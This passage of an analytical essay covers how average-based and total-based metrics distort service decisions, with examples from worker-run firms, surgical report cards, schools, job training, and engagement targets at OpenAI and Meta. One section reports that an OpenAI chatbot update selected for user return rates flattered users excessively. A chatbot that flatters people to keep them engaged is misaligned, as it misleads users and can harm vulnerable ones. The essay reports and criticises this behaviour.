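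The repugnant conclusion loses some of its force when people exist whether or not a service admits them. If the service has to choose between large benefits for a thousand people and tiny benefits for 200,000, the total and average views agree about which is better. One can still object that the large benefits matter more, but that is an objection to adding up benefits across people, and it applies to both views. The sadistic conclusion also changes, because a person who scores −10 in the service might score −15 outside it, in which case admitting them would help them.

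*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses the unserved level to define *uplift*, which a person and an algorithm achieve together if every type of person has a higher expected utility than they would have doing the task alone. This is stricter than the utilitarian test. Suppose 90% of people gain 2 points from an algorithm and 10% lose 3. The average gain is 1.5, so both utilitarian views favour having the algorithm, but it does not achieve uplift. If the people who lose could go back to working alone, the average gain would rise to 1.8 and nobody would be worse off, so there can be a good reason for some users to leave a service.

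The two views can disagree again if the service affects who exists, as a fertility clinic does. If a hospital turns away a patient who then dies, the number of people who ever live stays the same, so the total view and A1 still agree. But A2 counts the death as a departure from the population and could favour turning the patient away.

### Two users for whom the metrics err

Suppose nine people use a service and have an average well-being of 6. In the first case, a tenth person would have a well-being of 3 with the service and 1 without it. In the second case, the tenth person would spend two hours a week on the service and have a well-being of 4 with it and 5 without it. Nobody else is affected in either case. The table shows how each objective changes when the tenth person joins.

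| Objective | Served 3, unserved 1 | Served 4, unserved 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average well-being of people served | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Sum of well-being of people served | +3 | +4 |
| Average well-being of all ten people | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum of well-being of all ten people | +2 | −1 |

In the first case, the averaged objective wrongly rewards excluding someone whom the service helps, because it compares this person with the other users instead of with the life they would have otherwise. Excluding them removes their 3 points from the sum and removes them from the denominator, but the 1 point they have without the service isn't counted. The summed objective correctly rewards including them, but it overstates the benefit as 3 points instead of 2, because it counts them as having 0 points without the service.

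In the second case the summed objective gives the wrong answer, and so does a count of total hours, which rises by two. Hours of use are a poor measure of well-being, but replacing them with well-being doesn't fix the error. The sum still rises by 4, because the person's well-being is measured from a zero level of 0 rather than from the 5 they would have had unserved. The operator has to subtract that unserved level, which gives the correct change of −1.

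The averaged objective correctly penalizes recruiting this second person, but only because they are below the average of 6. If the existing users had averaged 3, it would have rewarded recruiting this person. An objective based on average hours would be just as unreliable.

Subtracting the unserved level is hard because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without the lessons over the same term. A randomised trial or a waiting list can give an estimate for a group, but it won't identify which pupils would be better off elsewhere. An operator that wants to keep its numbers up has little reason to find out.

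### Impossibility theorems and a single objective for AI

Eckersley (2019) uses the conflicts in population ethics to argue, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, that AI systems should not maximise a single objective function when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument starts from Arrhenius's theorem. In Eckersley's informal version, any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six implausible implications, including the repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

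Proofs of this kind compare a series of populations. One plausible principle requires the second population to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on until a final principle requires the first to be better than the last. No consistent ranking can satisfy all of these principles.

Eckersley considers several possible solutions. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being doesn't help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population would let the total far outweigh the average if technology allowed a much larger population. The n^a × A family has a similar weakness whenever a is above 0.

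Eckersley's preferred solution is to make the objective uncertain. One version lets the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. At least two comparisons in the circle must then remain undecided, because if only one did, the others would settle it.

Another version gives each comparison a probability. Every definite ranking violates at least one of the principles in a circle of n steps, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/n or more. With four steps, that minimum is 25%. Such a system could ask for human supervision when its uncertainty is too high, though Eckersley concedes that none of the options for acting under uncertainty is ideal.

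The mathematics also applies to service metrics that rank served populations of every size by their members' scores alone. No average, sum or compromise between them will satisfy all of the conditions. A tutoring service can still have a single sensible objective. If the same people exist whatever the service does, it can rank outcomes by the well-being of all of them, served or not. The repugnant and sadistic conclusions then don't arise, because both compare populations with different members.

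There may be other reasons not to give such a service a single objective. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between well-being, freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fairness in algorithmic decisions, but the population theorems don't establish that these conflicts exist. The theorems are more directly relevant to systems that influence who will be born. One of Eckersley's examples is software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests and would have to trade off patients' lifespans, quality of life and fertility.

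## Averages that restrict membership: worker-run firms, clubs, hospitals and schools

If a worker-owned firm splits its income equally among its workers, each worker does best when income per worker is highest. This objective is an average over a group whose size the workers control. Ward (1977, first published 1958) modelled such a firm in *The Firm in Illyria*, with Yugoslavia's worker-managed enterprises in mind. In the model, a rise in the price of the firm's product gives the workers a reason to expel some colleagues and produce less.

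### Ward's firm

Suppose L workers together make √L units of a product and sell each unit at a price p. They also pay a fixed cost F, such as rent, however many of them there are. Income per worker is then:

y = (p√L − F) / L

An extra worker shares the rent but adds less output than the one before. Income per worker peaks where its derivative with respect to L is zero:

F / L² − p / (2L√L) = 0

This gives √L = 2F / p. The price is in the denominator, so a higher price means fewer workers.

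A conventional firm hires workers at a wage w and maximises its profit, p√L − F − wL, which peaks at √L = p / (2w). The table compares the two firms when the fixed cost is 100 and the wage is 1.

| | Price 20 | Price 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm maximising income per worker: workers | 100 | 64 |
| Its output | 10 | 8 |
| Its income per worker | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Firm maximising profit: workers | 100 | 156 |
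| Its output | 10 | 12.5 |

If the worker-run firm kept all 100 workers at the higher price, it would take in 250 and have 150 left after rent, or 1.50 each. But the last worker adds only about 1.25 to revenue, so keeping that worker lowers the average income. The price rise increased what the last worker adds by a quarter, from 1 to 1.25, but it increased income per worker by half because the rent stayed the same.

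The conventional firm's profit is L × (y − w), where L is the number of workers, y is income per worker before wages, and w is the wage. Profit is therefore a total, the sum over all workers of income minus the wage, and the firm keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more than the wage, which is 1 here.

Putterman's survey of worker-run firms, *Labor-Managed Firms*, describes two further oddities of the model. A firm that maximises income per worker does best with more members when its fixed costs go up, because the rent is then shared among more people. With a price of 20, a rise in rent from 100 to 125 increases the best size from 100 workers to 156. In the model, people also end up in the wrong jobs. Someone who produces 1 elsewhere would add 1.25 at the firm above, but its members have no reason to let that person in.

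### Why workers rarely expel each other

In this example, expelling 36 of the 100 workers raises the income of the other 64 by only about 4%, from 1.50 to 1.56. If nobody knows in advance who will have to go, and the people expelled find work at the wage of 1, each worker's expected income falls to 1.36 (64% of 1.56 plus 36% of 1). Everyone would therefore vote against the expulsions. Putterman gives this as one reason why real firms might not behave like Ward's. Firms can also change their working hours, move people between products or use more of other inputs. In the longer run, high incomes attract new firms to the industry, and total output rises.

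Ellerman, in *On some alleged ‘problems’ and alleged ‘solutions’ in the labor-managed firm literature*, blames Ward's result on the assumption that one group of members can expel another for its own gain. A company's controlling shareholders would do much the same if they could. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1 each, and good news raises its value to 150. If the owners of 64 shares could force the other owners to sell their 36 at the old price, the company would pay out 36, and each remaining share would be worth 1.78 instead of 1.50. Ellerman adds that if the company was already using its resources well, the buyout money would have to come out of production, so output would fall just as demand rose. He doubts anyone would allow this in a company with widely dispersed shareholders, and finds it silly to assume that people who work side by side would do it to each other.

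I think Ellerman is right about worker-run firms, but his argument depends on who controls membership and doesn't remove the incentive to exclude people. Workers who vote on expulsions are part of the average themselves and could be expelled next, but a surgeon who turns away a risky patient faces no such threat.

The evidence from real firms mostly goes against Ward's prediction. Putterman reports that Chinese collective farms produced more when the government raised the prices it paid them. In 1992, Craig and Pencavel compared worker-owned plywood companies in the US Pacific Northwest with their conventional competitors. The cooperatives' output responded less to price changes than their competitors' did, but it did not fall when prices rose. The smaller response could be a weak form of Ward's effect or a preference for steady employment.

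Later studies suggest that workers do value steady employment. Delbono, Lanzi and Reggiani (2022), in *Beyond Illyria*, review three decades of research and conclude that when demand changes, conventional firms tend to adjust the number of jobs, while worker-run firms tend to adjust pay. In the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, both cooperatives and conventional firms expanded between 2010 and 2018. Profits grew fourteen-fold in conventional firms and by 53% in cooperatives, while employment grew by 19% and almost 25% respectively. (These figures cover all kinds of cooperatives, including those that belong to customers.)

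Delbono and colleagues therefore replace Ward's objective with a weighted sum of profit and employment. A study of Uruguayan firms from 1996 to 2005 estimated the weight on profit at 0.7 to 0.9. If the firm in the example gives profit a weight of 0.8 and each job a weight of 0.2, a job is worth a quarter of a unit of profit, so the firm hires as if the wage were 0.75. At a price of 20, it employs about 178 people and makes a small loss. At a price of 25, it employs about 278. Even this fairly small weight on jobs makes the firm larger than the conventional one at both prices.

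### Hired workers and entry fees

A worker-run firm can also protect its average by giving newcomers a job without making them members. Suppose the 100 members face a price of 25 and hire 56 outsiders at a wage of 1. Revenue is about 312, and after rent and wages the members have about 156 to share, or 1.56 each, which is as much as they could get by expelling 36 colleagues.

When a member retires and is not replaced by another member, the remaining members then each get more. With 50 members and 106 hired workers, each member would get about 2.12. Putterman describes a theory that successful cooperatives lose members in this way until only one is left, who is then the owner. Few cooperatives have followed that path exactly, though workers at some plywood cooperatives sold their firms to private owners and became employees. Delbono and colleagues report that about 70% of workers in Italy's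 worker-run firms are members.

Newcomers could instead pay to join. At a price of 25, a 101st member would earn about 1.50 instead of the 1 available elsewhere, a gain of 0.50. The existing members would together lose about 0.25. Any entry fee between about 0.25 and 0.50 therefore leaves everybody better off. If the firm keeps admitting people as long as such a fee exists, it grows to 156 workers, the same size as the conventional firm.

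Economists have shown that a market in memberships can remove the incentive to restrict entry, but Putterman notes that such markets are rare and work imperfectly. Ellerman objects that these markets turn workers' right to a say in the firm into something they have to buy. If new workers can't afford the price, the firm is under pressure to hire them as non-members, as happened at the plywood cooperatives.

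### Ng's objection to the theory of clubs

Economists use the word *club* for a group that shares something it can keep others from using, such as a swimming pool. James Buchanan worked out the best size for a club in 1965. More members means a smaller share of the cost for each, but also a more crowded pool. According to McNutt (1998), in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, Yew-Kwang Ng objected in 1973 that Buchanan had maximised the average net benefit instead of the total. (This is the same Ng who proposed number-dampened utilitarianism.)

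Suppose a pool costs 900 to run, and each of its s members values it at 100 minus the number of members. The two objectives are:

Net benefit per member = 100 − s − 900 / s

Total net benefit = 100s − s² − 900

The average benefit is highest with 30 members, who get 40 each, or 1,200 in total. The total benefit is highest with 50 members, who get 32 each, or 1,600 in total. Ng's condition for admitting someone is that they gain more than all the other members together lose from their presence. Under that condition the club stops growing at 50 members, because another person would value the pool at about 50 and lower its value to each of the 50 existing members by 1 point. A club run for the benefit of its current members would stop admitting people at 30, because the 31st person would lower everybody's benefit by about 0.03, even though that person would get almost 40 from joining.

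The better club size depends on whether the people left out can have their own pool. If 150 people want to swim and anyone can build another pool, five clubs of 30 give them a total of 6,000 points of benefit, while three clubs of 50 give them 4,800. Maximising the average within each club then also maximises the total for all 150 people. But if there is room for only one pool, a club of 30 produces 400 fewer points than a club of 50 and leaves 120 people with nowhere to swim.

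McNutt reports that several economists defended Buchanan against Ng. Elhanan Helpman and Arye Hillman thought the two disagreed because they had analysed different kinds of club problem, and the example supports their view. In both versions the best arrangement is the one with the highest total over all 150 people, including those without a pool.

Even when new clubs can form, some people may be left out. If 160 people form five clubs of 30, ten are left over. They would gain nothing from a pool of their own, because it would cost them 90 each. No club that maximises its own average would admit them. If every club took two of them, the 150 existing members would lose an eighth of a point each, or about 19 points in total, while the ten newcomers would gain almost 400 between them.

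### Surgical report cards

Hospitals provide better evidence of exclusion than worker-run firms do. At the end of 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started publishing both that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were.

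*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients despite the adjustment. Surgeons know things about a patient that the state's statisticians don't, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is. A weak surgeon's results are closest to a good surgeon's on easy cases. Finally, even if the adjustment is right on average, results vary more among sick patients, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

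The study used records for elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, taken from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. It compared changes in treatment and results in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Dranove and colleagues looked at patients who had bypass surgery and at everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had the operation. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on could affect who was in the first group but not the second.

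Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier between 1990 and 1994. The study measured illness by spending on a patient's hospital care in the previous year. That figure fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states and stayed about the same for those in the rest of the country. For heart attack patients, it rose by roughly 9% in both groups of states, so the population as a whole was not getting healthier.

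The report cards also changed who got bypass surgery after a heart attack. The share of patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before, and the main estimates show almost no change among sicker patients. When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass surgery rose by about 1 point among healthier patients and fell by about 1 point among sicker ones.

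The healthier patients had more operations but no measurable improvement in health. Among the sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis. These changes seem too large to come from bypass surgery alone. Angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon, also became less common in both groups, and patients waited longer for treatment.

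Counting only the people who had surgery changes the result. The one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point, in line with earlier studies that had concluded that New York's report cards saved lives. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by an estimated 0.45 points from a base of 33%, though the statistical evidence for this rise is marginal. Dranove and colleagues argue that the death rate after surgery fell because surgeons operated on healthier people, which would make the fall a composition effect.

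The evidence has three limitations. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations on elderly people, so the findings may not apply to all the others. When the analysis allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own long-run trend, that trend accounted for most of the changes in treatment, but not the changes in health. The data also end within four years of the first report card, so they don't show whether weak surgeons later stopped operating or improved.

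### Better matching or exclusion

A patient may benefit when a surgeon declines the case, if someone better suited takes it. Dranove and colleagues also found evidence of this. After the report cards came out, heart attack patients within the same hospital became more alike in how ill they were, and teaching hospitals received sicker patients. The average severity of illness among bypass patients fell by nearly a fifth at other hospitals but stayed about the same at teaching hospitals.

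Researchers can separate matching from exclusion by following everyone who needed treatment. If a surgeon refers a patient to someone better, the patient still gets treated, probably with a better result. In New York and Pennsylvania, sicker patients as a group received less angioplasty, waited longer and had worse health. So some patients probably went to better hospitals, but during those years the gains did not make up for the harm to sick patients overall.

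Dranove and colleagues suggest that states should report results for everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation. A hospital could then not improve its figures by not operating on a heart attack patient. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that surgeons there chose healthier patients. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points. These results only weakly support the proposal, because those report cards used less detailed data and Dranove and colleagues did not expect them to affect treatment much.

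### Payment per patient

An American hospital also has a reason to treat more people, because Medicare pays it for each admission. A healthy patient adds to the hospital's total payments and, being unlikely to die, will probably improve its published average death rate. A very sick patient also adds to the payments but may worsen the death rate.

The changes in bypass surgery fit this pattern. Surgeons did more operations on healthier patients, which both objectives reward. They did about the same number or fewer on sicker patients, depending on which states were used for comparison, so payment at best cancelled out the effect of the report cards. The number of angioplasties also fell despite payment, even though the death rates on these report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues think hospitals may have become more cautious about invasive procedures in general. They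 did not estimate the effect of payment separately, so their results don't show how much stronger the incentive to exclude would have been without it.

Scarcity can remove the conflict between raising an average and maintaining a total. Far more people need a kidney transplant than can get one, so a centre that turns away a risky patient can give the kidney to someone else and do just as many transplants. Medicare introduced a standard that compared deaths at each centre with the number expected, but it did not count patients who died on the waiting list against the centre. Stith and Hirth (2016), in *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior*, point out that even an enforced standard of this kind may not improve quality if a failing centre finds it easier to game the system than to improve.

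### Later evidence on surgeons

Surgeons say that report cards affect whom they treat. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of heart surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a tear in the aorta. The state published results for the bypass but not for the aortic repair. Because the risk is the same, a reluctance to do dangerous operations can't fully explain the answers. However, the survey covers only what surgeons say they would do.

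Changing which patients count towards published death rates seems to change how doctors behave. Some heart attack patients go into cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart can no longer pump enough blood, and many of them die. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* cites research showing that these patients are less likely to have an angioplasty in states that publish results. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat such patients after some authorities left them out of the published death rates. Their deaths no longer worsened a doctor's figures, though doctors got no reward for treating them.

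This remedy leaves the riskiest patients out of the average whether or not they are treated, while reporting on everyone with an illness includes them either way. In both cases, the doctor's decision to treat a patient no longer affects who is counted. The disadvantage of excluding the riskiest patients is that the published figures don't measure how well hospitals treat them.

A large English study by Vallance and colleagues found no sign that surgeons excluded patients after England began publishing death rates for individual bowel cancer surgeons. Hawkes (2018) reports in *Reporting bowel surgeons’ death rates did not lead to “gaming”* that the proportion of patients who had a planned major operation did not change, and that surgeons did not appear to exaggerate how ill their patients were. The Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons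 outcomes* (2018) adds that deaths after planned surgery fell substantially.

Measuring the proportion of patients who have surgery is a good way to look for exclusion, because it takes into account the people surgeons turn down. The proportion could still stay steady while the mix of patients having surgery changed. The study also compared England before and after publication without a control group. *No evidence of ‘gaming’ following publication of patient death rates*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, acknowledges that the study can't establish whether publication caused the fall in deaths.

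Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects of public reporting on patients' health, possibly including fewer deaths, but that results vary a lot between studies. A study's result can depend on whether the researchers followed everyone who was ill or only the patients who were treated. In New York and Pennsylvania, public reporting appeared to improve outcomes when researchers followed only treated patients, but appeared to worsen them when researchers followed everyone who was ill.

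### Schools

Schools can exclude a pupil from a test without expelling the pupil. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, David Figlio (2006) studied suspensions in several Florida school districts around the time the state introduced high-stakes tests. He compared pairs of pupils suspended for the same incident, across 41,803 incidents. Schools tended to punish the pupil with lower test scores more harshly throughout the year. This gap in punishment grew substantially around the time of the tests, but only in the grades that took them.

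This is hard to explain as better matching, since a weak pupil has no special need to be at home during test week. Special education is more ambiguous, because some of the pupils whom schools moved into it may have benefited, even if the school was acting to improve its rating. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, studied Texas in the 1990s, when schools could exempt some pupils from the tests that determined their ratings. They found that schools manipulated exemptions to a moderate degree to help their ratings.

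Schools usually get more money when they enroll more pupils, while their pass rates depend on who takes the test. A school that exempts a weak pupil from the test therefore raises its pass rate and keeps the money. The incentive to raise the pass rate conflicts with the incentive to keep enrollment up only if the pupil leaves the school altogether.

Some schools also push out pupils who would lower their average results. In 2018 Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, reported that about 19,000 pupils had left their state secondary school in the 12 months up to January of their final exam year. About half of them did not reappear at another state-funded school. Pupils who leave before that January do not count in their old school's published results. Some of these families had moved away or chosen to teach their children at home, so the figure is an upper limit on how many pupils schools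 pushed out.

### Job training

Training programmes for unemployed people face a similar problem if funders judge them by the share of trainees who find work. The easiest way to raise that share is to enrol people who would have found work anyway. From the 1980s, the US government ran a large programme of this kind under the Job Training Partnership Act and financially rewarded centres that did well on employment and wages. The programme had money for only a small fraction of eligible people, so a centre could be selective and still fill its places.

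A placement rate also doesn't measure how much the training helped. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the programme's short-term measures were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-term effects on trainees. As a result, choosing the most employable applicants made little difference to the programme's overall benefit, though it could still matter a great deal to the applicants a centre turned away.

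Centres could also choose when to count people. Trainees entered a centre's figures when they left the programme, and Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that centres timed these departures to increase their rewards. A centre could keep an unemployed trainee enrolled until the person found a job, or until a year in which one more failure would not reduce its reward.

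Staff do not always follow the incentive, however. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber studied who got into the programme at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. The caseworkers there favoured applicants with poor job prospects, even though the placement rate rewarded them for doing the opposite. Apparently they cared more about helping the people who were worst off than about the centre's figures.

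## Totals that expand membership: engagement and user growth

Companies that run social networks and chatbots mostly judge themselves by totals, such as hours of use or the number of people who visit each week. Turning someone away can raise a job-training centre's placement rate, but it can't raise a social network's total hours, because even someone who visits for a minute a week adds to them. The company therefore has a reason to sign up and keep almost anyone, whether or not the product does them any good.

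### Recruiting, retaining and lengthening use

Total use is the number of users multiplied by the average time each of them spends:

T = n × h

The number of users depends in turn on how many people join and how many stay. Suppose j people join each month, and a share r of the existing users is still there a month later. If neither changes, n settles at the level where the people who join exactly replace those who leave, so j = n × (1 − r). This gives:

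T = j × h / (1 − r)

A company can therefore recruit more people (raise j), retain more of them (raise r) or get each of them to use the product for longer (raise h). The table shows all three for a tutoring service that gains 10,000 pupils a month, keeps 80% of its pupils each month, and gives the average pupil 2 hours of lessons a month.

| Change | Pupils | Hours per pupil | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
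| None | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
| 10% more pupils join | 55,000 | 2 | 110,000 |
| Each pupil spends 10% longer | 50,000 | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Retention rises from 80% to 82% | 55,556 | 2 | 111,111 |

Two extra points of retention raise the number of pupils slightly more than a 10% rise in either of the other factors. The effect grows as retention rises. At 95%, one extra point raises the number of pupils by a quarter. So a product that already keeps nearly everyone gains the most from keeping the last few, some of whom may be trying to quit.

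Minutes of use can't be negative, so a person harmed by the product still adds to the total as long as they use it. Suppose four people use an app for 10, 20, 30 and 120 minutes a day, and the fourth is losing sleep over it. If that person cut down to 30 minutes, they would be better off, but total use would halve from 180 minutes to 90. Dividing by the number of users doesn't help, because the average would also halve, from 45 minutes to 22.5. The average would also rise if the three moderate users left.

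### Growth that lowers the average

Suppose an app has a million users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. It then attracts another 500,000 people who spend 6 minutes a day each, and the existing users don't change their habits. Total use rises by 10%, from 30 million minutes to 33 million. Time per user falls by 27%, from 30 minutes to 22. A team judged by time per user would call this growth a failure, although no one uses the app less than before.

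The average could fall even if the original users were spending more time. If the original million users went up to 32 minutes a day while the light users joined, the average would still fall to about 23 minutes. The team has to track the original users separately from the newcomers to see the increase.

The total doesn't distinguish between reaching more people and taking more time from existing users, which are very different achievements. The app could also have reached 33 million minutes without the half a million new users, by getting each of the original million to stay for another 3 minutes.

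### What online experiments can measure

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Bing appeared to be doing better, as queries per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements along the way.

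Kohavi and colleagues split total queries into the number of users, visits per user and queries per visit. They concluded that a search engine's operator should want people to come back more often but need fewer queries for each task. They pointed out that the number of users can't be a result of an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many people see each version. Such a test can therefore show whether people return or stay longer, but ordinarily it can't show whether a change would bring in new people.

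Experiments can also give the wrong result when they leave out real users. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) describes a test on the news site MSN that increased the number of items in a rotating panel from 12 to 16. Measured engagement fell, but this was a composition effect. Some users had become so active that a filter for automated traffic classified them as bots and removed them from the data. When the analysts restored these users, they found that engagement had risen.

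### The ChatGPT update called HH

By April 2025, OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people came back to ChatGPT each day or week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the default model for most users. Engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety, and tried these out on some users in A/B tests. The best performer was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

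The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, a new version, was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered people excessively. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to return to the previous version. Its staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked.

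Daily return measures how well a product retains its existing users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats regular return visits as a sign that people find the product useful. HH is a counterexample, at least over the length of an A/B test, because people came back more often to a version that the company soon judged to be worse. We don't know whether they would still have been coming back three months later.

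The episode was part of a longer problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that replaced HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only about two days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

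OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied users' emotional well-being in a survey of more than 4,000 people and a month-long study of 981. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most, and so contributed the most minutes to total use, had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more.

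After releasing its GPT-5 model in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, it would have lost only 0.07% of its users. A company that wants more users therefore gains little from keeping vulnerable people in particular. It gains far more from giving its chatbot a manner that makes hundreds of millions of people slightly more likely to return, even if that manner harms a small minority.

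### Safety changes and the goal of 5%

OpenAI made several changes after the HH episode. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks in long sessions, and parents could get an alert if their child talked about self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI also set up a council of outside experts on well-being.

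Some users found the new model cold. That same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Platformer, Altman declared a "code red". Use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

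The Information reported that growth had slowed after the release of GPT-5. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors growth had picked up again with two updates that made the model warmer. Those updates also made the model better at work tasks, so warmth may not explain the recovery. If it does, making the model colder had slowed user growth, which gave OpenAI a reason to reverse part of the change.

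A company can meet a target for daily users without reaching anyone new. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users who each visit on three days a week, which makes 300 million daily users on average. The company can raise that average by 5% by attracting another 35 million weekly users, or by getting the same 700 million to visit on 3.15 days a week.

### What OpenAI aims for

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its public commitments are mostly about time per user. It has written that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In its published rules for how its models should behave, the company also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

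None of this rules out trying to increase the number of users or the share who return. In a March 2026 interview (BG2Pod, *ChatGPT*, 2026), Turley said that OpenAI looks at weekly active users and retention, but that no single number is enough. Asked to divide 100 points among the measures, Turley put all of them on long-term retention, reasoning that people who still come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. This is a stricter test than daily return in an A/B test because it would not count people drawn only by short-lived novelty, but it would still count people who return because they have become dependent.

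OpenAI has also set targets for how many people it reaches. It wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In mid-2026 the company announced that it had passed a billion active users and said that people "use it more deeply" as they gain confidence in the technology, CTV News reported. So n grew, and h probably did too. By November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's leaders have told investors to expect 2.75 billion by 2030.

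The counting period matters when companies publish user numbers. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but rarely as a daily one. A target for monthly users therefore rewards reaching occasional users, while a target for daily users rewards getting people to make a habit of using the app.

### Meta's trial in 2026

In August 2026 four US states took Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to trial in Oakland, California. They accused it of designing features to addict children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Evidence from this trial and from one in Los Angeles earlier that year covers all three ways of raising total use.

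Lawyers in Los Angeles showed an internal document from 2018 containing the argument that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Instagram's minimum age is 13, but a 2015 document included an estimate that 30% of 10- to 12-year-olds in the United States were already using it (WYSU, 2026).

In one retention document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). In Oakland the states presented an internal study of tweens titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". If the fourfold difference held up, signing up one 11-year-old would add as many lasting users as signing up four older people. But children who join that early may be the keenest, in which case recruiting more of them would gain Meta less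 than the figure suggests.

The documents also state goals for time per user. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that a 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". In a 2015 email, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg replied in court that the company no longer has such goals.

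Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the reviews and pay of staff who worked on its products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. Ortutay (2026), in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, reports that Béjar was describing Instagram's attitude to children under 13. He had found tens of thousands of them on the app, and said Meta had no goals or metrics for checking the ages of users it suspected were too young.

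Meta denied the accusations. Zuckerberg had said in Los Angeles that enforcing an age limit can be very hard, and some children do get round it by giving a false date of birth. According to Shepparton News, when a lawyer suggested that the 2018 document contradicted Meta's stated policy, Zuckerberg answered that this mischaracterised what he was saying. He said the company had discussed building versions that children could use safely. In Oakland, Meta's lawyer accepted that some users struggle but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and lower well-being. Both sides cited the same internal survey, in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive.

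### The break reminder

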